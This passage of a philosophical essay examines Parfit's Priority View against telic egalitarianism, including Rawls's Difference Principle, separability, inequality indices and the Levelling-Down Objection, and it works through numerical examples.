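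Parfit bases his reading of Nagel on the only-child test, which he suspects Nagel would answer as a prioritarian. Dennis McKerlie (1994), in an article also titled *Equality and Priority*, agrees that Nagel gives priority to the worse off, and borrows the name "priority view" from Parfit's unpublished manuscript. But he thinks the priority in Nagel's essay depends on how people compare, since it goes to whoever is worse off than the others, however well off that person is.

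We can see the difference by raising all the children's levels by 1,000. In the city they would be at 1,020 and 1,010, and in the suburb at 1,025 and 1,009. If the second child has priority simply because he is worse off than the first, his claim is as strong as before. On Parfit's version of the Priority View, both children are now so well off that we have much less reason to favour one over the other. All the functions in the table would rank the suburb above the city.

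If McKerlie is right, Nagel could say that the only-child test does not apply to his view, because a principle for deciding between people's competing claims does not cover an only child. The test would then not show whether Nagel cares about the gap. McKerlie considers a principle of this kind, which gives priority to the worse off only when we must choose between different people. He thinks it will seem unsupported unless we explain it by the value of a gain to a single person at a certain level. That seems right, and it favours the Priority View as a justification for choosing the city, but it does not show that Nagel chose the city for that reason.

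### Rawls's Difference Principle

Rawls's Difference Principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, looks like an extreme form of the Priority View. As γ rises, the equal level that is as good as the unequal state falls towards 100 but never reaches it, because a large enough benefit to the better off always outweighs a small benefit to the worse off. But if we give the worst off absolute priority, we must prefer everyone at 101, or even at 100.1, to the unequal state.

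The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how demanding it is to give the worst off absolute priority. Darsh and everyone in some group have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh is slightly worse off than the others because he also has occasional headaches. We can use a pill either to stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or to cure everyone else of the illness. A rule called leximin ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, and uses the position of the next worst off only to break ties. Under leximin, we must help Darsh even if there are thousands of people in the group. Rawls can avoid this example because he applied his principle only to the basic structure of society, together with principles of equal liberty and opportunity, and to a representative member of the worst-off group rather than to individuals.

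Rawls thinks inequality is unjust if it harms the worst-off group, but not if it benefits them. Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off can accept both claims. Parfit therefore tests whether Rawls also cared about equality by considering what Rawls says about cases where only the better off can gain. Suppose two people could both be at 100, or one could be at 100 and the other at 200, and the extra 100 units can't be shared. A prioritarian must prefer the second outcome, because someone benefits and nobody loses, but an egalitarian might not prefer it.

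In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls gives three incompatible answers within a few pages. He writes that the Difference Principle is "strongly egalitarian" and that we should prefer an equal distribution unless another would make both people better off. By that standard, it is better for both to be at 100 than for one to be at 100 and the other at 200. But he also draws a diagram whose lines connect equally good outcomes, and these two outcomes are on the same line. He then says his principle is compatible with efficiency, which implies it is better for one of the two to be at 200.

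The inconsistency makes little practical difference, because Rawls often assumes that people's prospects are "close-knit", so that we cannot change one group's level without changing the others'. On this assumption, any inequality that does not benefit the worst off must harm them. But his answer matters for understanding what kind of view he held. Parfit thinks the appeal to efficiency expresses Rawls's real view, because it follows from Rawls's main argument. In that argument, people choose principles without knowing who they will be, wanting to do as well as possible for themselves and not caring whether others do better. Any of them might turn out to be the person at 200, so they have no reason to rule that outcome out. McKerlie also thinks Rawls's real condition is only that inequality must not harm the worst off, though he grants that this is controversial.

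McKerlie still sees a reason not to treat the Difference Principle as simply a version of the Priority View. Suppose the worst-off group in a rich society are at 120 but could have been at 130, while the worst-off group in a poor society are at 60 and could not have been better off. On Rawls's principle, the rich society is unjust and the poor one is not. If we instead rank outcomes by how well off the worst off are, the rich society is better. McKerlie suggests that Rawls may have meant only to say which distribution is fair, not which society is the better outcome.

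Parfit also doubts that priority alone could justify Rawls's Difference Principle. If we don't care whether some people are worse off than others, it is hard to see why the smallest benefit to the worst off should count for more than any benefit to anyone else. He thinks Brian Barry's reading of Rawls explains this better. On that reading, we begin with equal shares, because the natural lottery is arbitrary, and then allow only those inequalities that are not worse for the worst off, which gives them a veto. Rawls would then recommend what a prioritarian would, but partly for egalitarian reasons.

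### Whole lives, moments and needs

The examples so far give each person a single level, but people's levels change during their lives. Parfit asks whether we should give priority to people who are worse off in their lives as a whole, people who are worse off at the time, or people with more urgent needs. Suppose Ann will spend half her life at 10 and the other half at 90, while Bob is at 40 throughout. While Ann is at 10, we can give five units to one of them. If we measure a life by its average level, Ann's is at 50 and Bob's is at 40, so Bob has priority when we compare whole lives. Ann has priority if we consider only the present, when she is at 10 and Bob is at 40.

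People with urgent needs are usually badly off at the time, but not always. Someone who is disabled but otherwise fortunate may need a wheelchair more urgently than a less fortunate able-bodied person needs anything. Parfit imagines that we can pay either to treat a painful illness that sometimes strikes the rich, or to provide sports grounds and seaside holidays for an equal number of poor people. The treatment would bring little relief, and everyone involved would prefer a holiday to that much relief. Even with the illness, the rich have better lives as a whole. If we still choose the treatment because the need for it is more urgent, we give a smaller benefit to people who are better off. Parfit doesn't find this view absurd, but he says it is not egalitarian in any sense, and he sets it aside.

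Nagel says that what matters is people's prospects over their whole lives, but he also says that we should meet the most urgent needs first, whoever has them. In one sentence he combines the two, giving priority to people who, taking their lives as a whole, have more urgent needs. Parfit thinks Nagel overlooked the conflict between these claims, since someone can have very urgent needs now and still have a much better life as a whole than someone whose needs are less urgent.

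The worse off could be people whose lives as a whole are worse, or people who are worse off at a particular time. Parfit avoids choosing between these by assuming that in his examples the same people are worse off in both respects. Most writers, including Nagel and Rawls, choose whole lives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the Priority View in terms of lifetime well-being. In a note, Parfit says that his own views about personal identity provide an argument for considering people at particular times instead. He adds that doing so would move us towards negative utilitarianism, which is chiefly concerned with reducing suffering.

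One objection to applying priority only to moments is that it can favor a change that makes every life go worse. Suppose the two halves of the Divided World exchange levels midway through life, as Temkin's two servants exchange fortunes, so that everyone spends half of life at 100 and half at 200. If a life's level is its average, every life is at 150, and moving everyone to 140 throughout would lower each life by ten units. If we apply priority to whole lives, we must think this change is for the worse, whatever *f* we use. But if we apply it to moments, half the people are at 100 at any time before the change, so with a γ above 1.17 we must think it an improvement. Someone who wants to avoid this result while still giving priority to moments could deny that the value of a life is the average of its moments.

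## Whether the levels of other people matter

Prioritarians and telic egalitarians can both prefer the equal state of the Divided World, so we can't tell from that preference which view someone holds. We can learn more by adding a third person, whose level is the same whatever we choose, and asking whether someone's judgment about which outcome is better depends on his level.

On the Priority View it does not, because the view's ranking is separable: people whose levels are the same in both outcomes make no difference to which outcome is better. Any ranking that adds up *f*(level) has this property. Suppose A and B are at *a* and *b* in one outcome and at *a*′ and *b*′ in another, while C is at *c* in both. The difference in value between the outcomes is

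[*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) + *f*(*c*)] − [*f*(*a*′) + *f*(*b*′) + *f*(*c*)] = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) − *f*(*a*′) − *f*(*b*′),

and *c* has dropped out. If there are more unaffected people, their terms cancel in the same way.

Utilitarians also have a separable ranking, since their *f* is the level itself. Separability therefore distinguishes utilitarians and prioritarians from egalitarians who care about the gaps between people, but not from each other.

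### A third person

Suppose we can put A at 100 and B at 200, or both at 130, without affecting C. An egalitarian multiplies the level of the worst-off person by 5, the middle person's by 3 and the best-off person's by 1, and adds the results. For three people, this total is nine times the value given by the average-gap formula with *k* at 0.5.

| C's level | A at 100 and B at 200 | A and B both at 130 | Better outcome |
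|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×0 + 3×100 + 1×200 = 500 | 5×0 + 3×130 + 1×130 = 520 | Equal pair |
| 1,000 | 5×100 + 3×200 + 1×1,000 = 2,100 | 5×130 + 3×130 + 1×1,000 = 2,040 | Unequal pair |

In both rows, moving to the equal pair gives A 30 units and takes 70 from B. When C is at 0, A's gain has a weight of 3 and B's loss a weight of 1, so the gain counts for 90 and the loss for 70. When C is at 1,000, the weights are 5 and 3, so the weighted gain of 150 is smaller than the weighted loss of 210. The verdict changes when C's level passes 170.

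The gaps between people also explain the change. B's fall from 200 to 130 brings him closer to C if C is at 0, but leaves him further behind if C is at 1,000. When C is at 0, the move reduces the sum of the gaps between all three pairs of people from 400 to 260. When C is at 1,000, the sum falls only from 1,800 to 1,740, which is too small an improvement to justify the loss of 40 units from the total.

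Prioritarians may disagree with each other about A and B. With γ at 2, the unequal pair is better, because it is as good as two people at 133.3. With γ at 3, it is only as good as two people at about 126.5, so the equal pair is better. But no prioritarian changes her answer when C's level changes. (These functions have no value at 0, so to apply them we should put C at 1 instead.)

A ranking can also be separable without being based on a sum. A rule that ranks outcomes only by the level of the worst-off person ranks the two outcomes equally when C is at 0, because C is the worst off in both, but it ranks the equal pair higher when C is at 1,000. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the levels of the next worst-off person, so it ranks the equal pair higher in both cases. We can therefore give the worse off absolute priority without considering the levels of people our choice can't affect.

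Under the egalitarian formula, the levels of unaffected people can matter a great deal when there are many such people. Suppose that C is replaced by 998 people, all at the same level. If they are at 0, a unit for A counts three times as much as a unit for B. If they are at 1,000, a unit for A counts only a thousandth more than a unit for B. A and B are then the two worst-off people in the world, and the formula gives A, the worse off, almost no priority over B because they are almost equally far behind everyone else.

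### A choice on one side of the ocean

We can turn the example into a test for the Divided World by putting A and B on one side of the ocean and C on the other. Officials on the first side must choose between the unequal pair and the equal pair, and they have never heard of C. Suppose an egalitarian first believes that C is at 0 and approves of the equal pair. If she then learns that C is at 1,000, she must say that the unequal pair would have been better, even though the choice does not affect C's level and she was right about how much A and B stood to gain or lose.

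Someone might think the gap across the ocean is bad but be sure that it has no bearing on a choice that affects only one side. She can't hold both beliefs if she accepts the average-gap formula. She could limit the Principle of Equality to people in one community, which would make C irrelevant to the officials' choice, but only while C lives elsewhere. If C is a neighbour whose level the choice can't affect, the same reversal happens within one community.

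The case for independence is clearest when the unaffected people are dead. If the telic view covers everyone who ever lives, C might stand for Stone Age hunter-gatherers. Suppose a health service must choose between two programmes, one of which would leave its patients more equal but with less benefit in total. Archaeologists then discover that early people lived much better than we had thought. It would be strange if the health service had to read the archaeologists' report before it could know which programme would have the better outcome. On the Priority View, it needs to know only how well off the affected people are.

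The objection is that facts about the Stone Age seem irrelevant even when we have them. An egalitarian might reply that we seldom know everything that affects how good an outcome is, and have to go by our best estimate, but that only addresses the worry that such facts are hard to find.

A better reply is that fairness is a relation between people, so we should expect it to depend on the levels of people we can't affect. Andrea can't tell whether one piece of candy is an unfair share until she knows how many Rebecca has. Similarly, C's level is the same in both outcomes, but if she is at 0, she is 200 units behind B in one and 130 behind him in the other. If she has a complaint about being worse off than B, the move to the equal pair reduces it. Anyone who calls her unaffected and concludes that she is irrelevant is assuming that only people's levels matter, which the egalitarian denies.

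This reply shows that the egalitarian is consistent, and that she should welcome the dependence on C rather than treat it as a defect of one formula. The reply is more convincing in some cases than in others. If A, B and C work in the same office, we may well think that what A and B should get depends on what C already has, though considerations of justice may be influencing us. It is much harder to believe that B's fall is worse because it leaves him further behind people across an ocean that no one has crossed.

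Egalitarians' concern for unaffected people also complicates the only-child test. In his 2012 article, Parfit points out that if we can help only Tom, who is at 10, and most other people are at 50, egalitarians still have an equality-based reason to help him. The same is true of a child at 9 who has no siblings, if most other people are better off. Someone who finds it just as urgent to help this child may therefore be a telic egalitarian with a wide scope. We can test this by asking whether she would find it less urgent if everyone else were at 5, since raising him to 10 would then increase inequality. Parfit allows that egalitarians can often ignore the rest of the world when choosing between benefits to relatives or friends, but his question is about strangers.

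### An inequality index inside the Priority View

Some philosophers doubt that this structural difference separates people who value equality from those who don't. The World Health Organization commissioned three papers on the question, which *Economics and Philosophy* published together in 2015. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Equality versus Priority*, Voorhoeve (2015) includes a reason in his definition of egalitarianism, which is that inequality is bad in itself because it is unfair. His definition of prioritarianism mostly describes the form of a ranking, so a person may be able to hold the egalitarian's reason and still accept the prioritarian's ranking.

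Fleurbaey (2015) argues in *Equality versus Priority* that we should separate the reasons for a preference from its content, and that someone can like both equality and separability. He points out that we can rewrite a prioritarian ranking as the average level reduced by an index of inequality. For any distribution, there is a level that would be exactly as good if everyone had it. The index is the gap between that level and the average, as a proportion of the average.

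With the reciprocal formula (γ = 2), that level is 133.3 for the unequal state. This is one ninth below the average of 150, so the index is one ninth. In the table, "levelled down" means that the people at 200 fall to 100 and nobody gains.

| State | Average | Inequality index | Average reduced by the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal state, 100 and 200 | 150 | 1/9 | 133.3 |
| Equal state, everyone at 140 | 140 | 0 | 140 |
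| Levelled down, everyone at 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last column ranks the states in the same order as the sum of *f*(level). But a reader could think the table expresses a pluralist egalitarian's view, which values a high average and subtracts something for inequality. Levelling down brings the index to zero, so the table seems to show an improvement in one respect, though the outcome is worse overall.

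We can see how such an egalitarian could have a separable ranking by applying the index to A and B again, with C first at 10 and then at 1,000. Moving to the equal pair lowers the index from 0.748 to 0.711 when C is at 10, but only from 0.567 to 0.564 when C is at 1,000. It lowers the average by 13.3 units in both cases, which is 12.9 per cent when C is at 10 and 3.1 per cent when C is at 1,000. The fall in the index and the percentage fall in the average both depend on C's level, but when we combine them, the unequal pair is always slightly better. An egalitarian who accepts this index still compares A and B with C, but the comparison never affects which outcome she prefers.

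For the egalitarian, though, it is something of an accident that C never matters. She thinks inequality is bad, and how much of it we could remove depends on C, but her way of measuring inequality and weighing it against the average happens to cancel C's influence. A prioritarian has a simpler explanation of why C does not matter, since she never compared A and B with C. If an egalitarian adopted the index because she already thought C irrelevant, we may wonder whether she was concerned with comparisons between people at all.

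Being able to rewrite a ranking in this way also doesn't show that people who accept it value equality. For two people, the utilitarian sum is twice the better-off person's level minus the gap between them. If they are at 100 and 200, this is 400 − 100 = 300. Levelling down removes the penalty for inequality in this formula too, but no one would conclude that utilitarians object to inequality. Fleurbaey's version is more significant because a prioritarian, unlike a utilitarian, always thinks it better to move units from a better-off person to a worse-off one, if nothing else changes and their positions aren't reversed. In that sense, equality always counts in favour of an outcome on the prioritarian's view, whatever her reason for holding it.

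### Broome's defence of the distinction

In *Equality versus Priority: A Useful Distinction*, Broome (2015) accepts that prioritarians give value to equality. He thinks they still differ from egalitarians because only prioritarianism has an additively separable value function. In his example, egalitarians must think alternative G is better than alternative H, while prioritarians must think the two are equally good.

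Two certain outcomes for the same people could not divide the views so sharply. They have the same total under every possible *f* only if they contain the same levels, and then an egalitarian who looks only at levels will also think them equally good. The alternatives must therefore arrange the same levels in different ways, which a coin toss can do. In the first gamble, heads leaves A and B both at 100 and tails leaves them both at 200. In the second, heads leaves A at 100 and B at 200, and tails does the reverse. A prioritarian who averages the two possible totals gets *f*(100) + *f*(200) for both gambles. An egalitarian prefers the first, because it can't lead to inequality and the second must.

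This example shows that adjusting *f* can't remove every disagreement between the views. A defender of Fleurbaey's position could reply that the example applies only to egalitarians whose ranking is not separable. But suppose someone reached the prioritarian ranking because she thought inequality unfair. She would have to either be indifferent between the gambles, although only one of them leads to inequality, or give up the ranking when chance is involved. Indifference seems odd given her reason, so the example is some evidence that this reason doesn't fit a separable ranking very well.

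Broome also questions whether prioritarianism is intelligible. Some critics suspect that we can't distinguish the size of a benefit from how much it adds to the value of the outcome. If they're right, we might have no way to distinguish *f*(level) from the level itself, and a prioritarian would be hard to tell from a utilitarian who measured well-being on a different scale. But both would still have a separable ranking, so separability could distinguish them from an egalitarian for whom C matters.

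### The same ranking for different reasons

People who share a ranking that is not separable can also have different reasons for it. Someone might use the weights 5, 3 and 1 only because she thinks the good of people who are relatively worse off should count for more. Her ranking of A and B depends on C's level, as an egalitarian's does, but she need not think that inequality is bad in itself or that benefits matter less at higher absolute levels. McKerlie reads Nagel in a similar way. The test with C can show that a person isn't a prioritarian in Parfit's sense, but not that she objects to inequality itself.

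The third paper in the symposium, *Equality versus Priority: A Misleading Distinction* (2015), argues that the choice between the two views is misconceived. It argues that we should ask why unequal distributions matter other than as means to unrelated goals such as maximising well-being. Its answer is that reducing inequalities in well-being serves a commitment to people's equal moral status, and that in some circumstances this commitment can make someone resemble a prioritarian. This gives another reason to care about distribution, but it doesn't clearly explain a preference for the equal state of the Divided World. People separated by an ocean can have the same moral status whatever their levels of well-being, and it is hard to see how a gap that no one knows about would change that.

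Parfit writes that when prioritarians and egalitarians agree about what to do, they disagree only about which facts give us reasons to do it. He thinks this makes the distinction between them important, because we should reject a moral theory that is wrong about what makes outcomes better or worse, even if it reaches the right verdicts.

In his 1991 lecture, Parfit discusses Ronald Dworkin's suggestion that, when resources are unequal, the final evil may be that some people can regret being cheated of "the chances others have had" for a valuable life. Parfit asks why Dworkin mentions other people, since it would still be an evil if nobody had had these chances. He thinks the real evil is that these people were cheated of chances they could have had. He adds in a note that it may also be unfair if others had the chances and these people did not, so he doesn't claim that priority can account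 for everything in Dworkin's remark.

The Priority View has what Nagel calls "a built-in bias towards equality", because a benefit of a given size does more good if it goes to the worse off of two people. Parfit therefore says that, in a looser sense, we might call prioritarians Non-Relational Egalitarians. He says that Rawls, too, is at most an egalitarian of this kind, at least in the content of his principle. More recently, Subramanian, who calls both sides egalitarians, has connected the contrast between absolute and relative levels with whether the value of a person's benefit depends on the distribution. The choice of name changes little, since prioritarians will still ignore C's level when ranking outcomes for A and B, while people who think inequality is bad in itself may not.

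Parfit's 2012 article also compares two worlds without inequality. In Hell One, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In Hell Two, a billion people each suffer one minute of agony. Hell Two contains more agony in total, about 1,900 years compared with 1,500, but Parfit thinks Hell One is clearly worse. Prioritarians can explain why, because they think further suffering matters more for someone who already has to endure so much. Parfit argues that egalitarians can't, because everyone in each world is equally badly off.

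The example is less decisive than he suggests. It drops his usual assumption that the same people exist in both outcomes, so a pluralist egalitarian has to say whether she values total or average well-being. If she values the average, as in the average-gap formula, she will also think Hell One worse, since the average person there suffers for a century. But adding a million people to Hell One who each suffered for 99 years would then improve the average, and there would be little inequality to outweigh this because almost everyone would be at nearly the same level. An egalitarian could avoid this problem by no longer valuing the average, and still think inequality bad. Someone might also think Hell One worse because they believe that no number of one-minute agonies could add up to a century of agony, which is a different belief from the Priority View.

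It is easier to see that reasons matter if we keep the population the same and imagine two people who both rank outcomes by the reciprocal formula. One is a prioritarian, and the other is an egalitarian who thinks that inequality is unfair and accepts Fleurbaey's index as the measure of it. They agree about every choice between certain outcomes, and both think it much worse for everyone to be at 100 than for half to be at 100 and half at 200. But the egalitarian must think that lowering the better-off half to 100 removes some unfairness, because the index falls from one ninth to zero. The prioritarian can do the same calculation and see only a loss of 100 units for each person in that half.

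## The Levelling-Down Objection

Suppose a disaster reduces everyone in the better-off half of the Divided World from 200 to 100. The people across the ocean never hear of it and gain nothing. A telic egalitarian must say that this outcome is in one way better, since everyone is now equally well off. Many people find this very hard to believe. Parfit calls their complaint the Levelling-Down Objection, and notes that Raz and Temkin had already suggested something like it.

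### The argument and its cases

We can set out the objection in six steps:

1. According to telic egalitarians, inequality is bad in itself.
2. If something is bad in itself, its disappearance is in one way a change for the better, however it comes about.
3. Inequality can disappear because the better off lose and nobody gains.
4. So telic egalitarians must believe that such a change is in one way better.
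5. But there is nothing good about such a change.
6. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Parfit uses two main cases. In one, a natural disaster strips the better off of their extra resources and leaves them as badly off as everyone else. In the other, we destroy the eyes of the sighted only to make them blind too, which does nothing to help the blind. The telic view implies that each change is in one way an improvement, and Parfit thinks we can plausibly regard this implication as "monstrous, or absurd". An egalitarian who objects only to inequality in resources could avoid the second case but would still face the first. She would also have to explain why it is bad for some people to have less money than others but not bad for some to be blind while others can see.

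In his 2012 article, Parfit adds a version in which everyone is harmed. Some people have good eyesight and others are partly blind, and then everyone becomes completely blind. Similarly, both halves of the Divided World might fall to 50. This would remove the inequality as completely as a move to 140 would, so telic egalitarians must consider it better in the same respect.

Another of Parfit's cases makes a useful comparison with blinding the sighted. After some genetic change, all children are born as twins, one of whom is always blind, and surgeons transplant one eye from each sighted twin to the other. The babies can't consent, and some people will think the policy violates the rights of the sighted twins. Parfit is inclined to think it justified, but a telic egalitarian need not agree, since she can think that rights matter more here than equality. She only has to accept that it would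 be in one way better if everyone had one eye. Parfit thinks this is clearly true, because it would be much better for the twins who would otherwise be blind.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the sighted twin would be at 100 and the blind twin at 60. The transplant would put both at 95, and blinding the sighted twin would put both at 60. Each change removes a gap of 40, so if equality is good in itself, each is better in the same way and to the same extent. Critics can say that the only good thing about the transplant is the blind twin's gain of 35, and that without this gain nothing good remains.

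The objection is about whether levelling down is good in any respect, not whether it would be wrong. Nearly all telic egalitarians are pluralists, and they can agree that blinding people would be a terrible crime. In the disaster, nobody does anything wrong, but the telic egalitarian must find some good in it. To disagree with her, we must claim that equality is not good in any respect when it comes about in this way.

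For the same reason, we should be careful with the phrase "other things being equal". In an online discussion of the lecture in University at Buffalo's *Parfit* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Kershnar argues that if equality is intrinsically good, then levelling down is good, other things being equal. But other things are never equal when we level down, because some people lose. A pluralist can therefore accept Kershnar's conditional and reply that it never applies. This reply doesn't work against Parfit's version, in which levelling down would only be better in one way.

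### Who escapes the objection

Deontic egalitarians don't think inequality makes outcomes worse, so they need not welcome the disaster. They can also believe that we have a reason to remove inequality only when doing so would benefit the worse off. But not every view about justice is limited in this way. In "Justice as Equality" (1975), Christopher Ake considers someone who suddenly comes into good fortune, perhaps through her own efforts. He says that, strictly speaking, it would be just to impose burdens on her simply to restore equality, though other values would override this claim of justice. On Ake's view, there is a moral reason to level down, and critics can object to this reason much as they object to the telic egalitarian's claim about outcomes.

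Jonathan Wolff (2000) argues that it is sometimes right to level down even if this doesn't benefit the worst off, because some inequalities have a symbolic meaning. For example, a town might have a single bench that only members of one caste may use. If the town can't open the bench to everyone, we may think the town should remove it, even if this gives nobody a new place to sit. Parfit could reply that the excluded people benefit by no longer being insulted, or that the insult was bad rather than the difference in well-being. In either case, the example doesn't help the telic view in the Divided World, where the gap can't insult anyone because nobody knows about it.

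Prioritarians escape the objection because they think every loss makes the outcome worse and see no value in itself in narrowing the gap between people. Brown (2003) argues in *Giving Up Levelling Down* that prioritarians are no less vulnerable than egalitarians, given his analysis of what it means to be better in some respect. Fleurbaey's rewriting of the prioritarian ranking shows why someone might think so, because it includes an inequality index that falls when we level down. But a prioritarian can deny that every term in a formula stands for something she cares about. In her view, outcomes are better or worse only in how well things go for each person, and levelling down is better for no one.

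### Strong and Moderate Egalitarians

Telic egalitarians who accept that levelling down is in one way better can still disagree about whether it is ever better all things considered. Strong Egalitarians think it can be, because they regard inequality as so bad that it can make an outcome worse overall even if it is worse for no one. Moderate Egalitarians think that such inequality makes the outcome worse in one way, but that the benefits to the better off always outweigh it.

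Several writers had dismissed the Moderate view as trivial, since they thought equality could hardly matter if it is always outweighed when we could achieve it only by levelling down. Parfit replies that the view would be trivial only if any gain in benefits, however small, could outweigh any loss of equality, however large. Moderates don't believe this. They think that when an inequality is worse for no one, it must come from benefits to some people, so the gains and losses "roughly march in step" and there can't be a great loss of equality without great benefits.

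We can check this by starting with everyone at 100 and letting some people rise. Parfit gives the first three cases in the table, and we added the last two.

| People who rise from 100 | Rise in average level | Rise in average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Half, to 101 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half, to 110 | 5 | 5 |
| Half, to 200 | 50 | 50 |
| A tenth, to 200 | 10 | 18 |
| A hundredth, to 200 | 1 | 1.98 |

In Parfit's cases, the two columns are identical. A Moderate can therefore prefer half at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, and still reject some large gains when other people lose. In Parfit's example, half are at 70 and half at 200. Compared with everyone at 100, the better-off half gain 100 units each and the worse-off half lose 30 each. The gains are more than three times the losses, but a Moderate may still think this outcome worse.

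The average-gap formula, *V* = *A* − *k* × *G*, gives these rankings if *k* is 0.75. A population with everyone at 100 scores 100. One with half at 100 and half at 200 scores 150 − 0.75 × 50 = 112.5, and one with half at 70 and half at 200 scores 135 − 0.75 × 65 = 86.25.

### Kagan's counterexample

Parfit's examples all divide people into equal halves. In a note, he reports a possible counterexample from Shelly Kagan, in which a very few people become much better off than everyone else. This adds very little to the sum of benefits, but on some views it greatly reduces equality. Parfit replies that the loss of equality is great if we measure inequality by how far people fall short of the best-off person, but not on the measures he finds more plausible, which compare people with the average or with everyone better off than they are.

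His reply is right about the size of the loss. If one person in a thousand rises from 100 to 200, the average level rises by 0.1. The average shortfall from the best-off person rises from 0 to 99.9, while the average gap rises only to about 0.2. But a Moderate needs the loss to be small compared with the gain, and the average gap rises by about twice as much as the average level. If a tenth of the people rise to 200 and *k* is 0.75, the outcome scores 110 − 0.75 × 18 = 96.5, which is less than 100. Someone who applies this formula to every case is therefore a Strong Egalitarian. If that tenth rose to 1,100 instead, the score would fall to 65, so on this view the outcome gets worse as they gain more.

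We can find the highest *k* that avoids this result. Suppose a share *p* of people rise by *d* units from a position of equality. The average rises by *pd*. Two people drawn at random come from different groups with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the average gap rises by 2*p*(1 − *p*)*d*. The outcome improves only if

*k* < 1 / [2(1 − *p*)].

If half the people gain, *k* can be anything below 1. If a tenth gain, *k* must be below about 0.56, and as the proportion who gain approaches zero, the limit falls towards 0.5. The formula is therefore Moderate however few people gain only if *k* is at most 0.5. But it ranks a population with half at 70 and half at 200 below one with everyone at 100 only if 135 − 65*k* is less than 100, which requires *k* to be above about 0.54, so no value of *k* gives Parfit both results.

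This matters less than it may seem, because Parfit doesn't need the figure of 70. With *k* at 0.5, an outcome with half the people at 65 and half at 200 scores 98.75, so a Moderate who accepts the limit can still reject an outcome with a much larger sum of benefits. She can also prefer the equal state of the Divided World, with everyone at 140, if *k* is above 0.2. Any *k* between 0.2 and 0.5 therefore supports Parfit's judgement about the Divided World without ever making levelling down better all things considered.

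The limit on inequality's weight is much lower if we add up the gaps instead of averaging them. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, imagines one person at 2 and everyone else at 1. If there are a thousand other people, there are a thousand gaps of one unit, and levelling down would remove them all but lose only one unit of well-being. To say that this would be worse all things considered, we must give each unit of gap less than a thousandth of the weight of a unit of well-being. With a million other people, it must be less than a millionth. Gustafsson concludes that on this measure, which he finds in Temkin, inequality can have almost no weight. He notes that measures based on the average avoid the problem, but they lose the simple idea that two unfair differences are twice as bad as one.

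Gustaf Arrhenius has suggested counting each pair of equally well-off people as good, as well as counting each unequal pair as bad. Gustafsson points out that this makes the difficulty worse, because levelling down would then create a thousand good pairs besides removing a thousand bad ones. A Strong Egalitarian could avoid the argument by saying that levelling down is better all things considered here, but this is hard to believe when it only takes a unit away from someone.

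### A view that is Moderate in all the cases

We can keep Parfit's own figures and still answer Kagan by changing how quickly the weights fall as people become better off. With *k* at 0.75, the average-gap formula gives a *negative* weight to further gains for the people at the very top. Suppose we instead give the worst-off share *q* of people a total weight of

1 − (1 − *q*)³.

The worst-off half then has a weight of 0.875 and the best-off half 0.125. The worst-off nine tenths have 0.999, leaving 0.001 for the top tenth. Every group has a positive weight, so a benefit to anyone raises the score. The score is the expected level of the worst off of three people drawn at random. With two people, it would be the average-gap formula with *k* at 0.5.

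| Outcome | Average-gap formula, *k* = 0.5 | Average-gap formula, *k* = 0.75 | Worst off of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half at 100, half at 200 | 125 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Half at 70, half at 200 | 102.5 | 86.25 | 86.25 |
| Nine tenths at 100, a tenth at 200 | 101 | 96.5 | 100.1 |

The last column gives a Moderate everything Parfit wanted, but it penalizes inequality severely. When a tenth of the people gain 100 units each, the average rises by 10 but the score rises by only 0.1, because the new inequality cancels 99 per cent of the gain. If everyone else lost slightly more than a tenth of a unit each, the outcome would be worse than everyone at 100. Someone who finds this too severe can return to the average-gap formula with *k* at 0.5 and give up the verdict about 70.

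The repair also does not answer the original objection. If the top tenth fell back to 100, this Moderate would think the outcome slightly worse all things considered, but she would still think it better in one respect, because the inequality had disappeared.

### A value that never decides such cases

In the University at Buffalo discussion, Kershnar grants that the Moderate view is coherent but thinks we can ignore the value it gives to equality. If equality never outweighs even a small loss in cases designed to display its importance, he says, it matters less than a rounding error. Jim Delaney replies that inequality may still be worth regretting even if other values always outweigh equality. He also points out that not all cases involve levelling down, and gives Parfit's example of half the people at 70 and half at 200.

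Delaney's second point answers Kershnar's charge. Equality never decides a choice in which some people gain and nobody loses, because the benefits that create the inequality always outweigh it. When some people gain and others lose, greater equality can justify losses much larger than the gains. With *k* at 0.5, a unit for the worse-off half of the Divided World counts three times as much as a unit for the better-off half.

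But Kershnar adds that prioritarians could justify Parfit's rankings too, and he is right. With γ at 3, a prioritarian thinks half the people at 100 and half at 200 is as good as everyone at 126.5, while half at 70 and half at 200 is only as good as everyone at 93.4. She also prefers a tenth at 200 and the rest at 100 to everyone at 100. Her rankings match the Moderate's in every case in the table, without her having to find anything good in levelling down. To defend her view, a Moderate therefore needs some reason to believe in equality besides these verdicts.

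### Accepting the conclusion

Some egalitarians accept that levelling down is in one way better. Temkin thinks a world in which only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one in which everyone is, but he denies that we should therefore blind everybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." When everyone is blind, nobody is unfairly worse off than anyone else, and he counts this as something good about an otherwise terrible outcome.

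Temkin's defenders can also explain why most of us see nothing good in levelling down. Suppose *k* is 0.3. When the better-off half of the Divided World fall to 100, the average falls by 50, and removing the inequality makes up for only 15 of this. We naturally attend to the greater evil and may overlook a smaller good that comes with it, especially when we imagine people losing their sight.

We can't remove the inequality and leave everything else unchanged. If two people are at different levels, we can make them equal only by raising one or lowering the other. If we raise the worse-off person, we may approve because she benefits. If we only lower the better-off person, the loss may hide whatever is good about the equality. So critics can't be sure that the disaster is in no way better just because it seems so terrible, and Temkin can't cite our approval of more equal outcomes as evidence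 for his view when the worse off gain from them.

The explanation would be more convincing if other small goods were equally hard to see in great disasters. But if an earthquake destroyed a city and also put out a fire in one house, we could easily pick out the one good effect while regretting the rest. Temkin can only report that he sees a similar good effect when the better-off half fall to 100, and many people who look for one don't find it.

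### Equality that has to benefit someone

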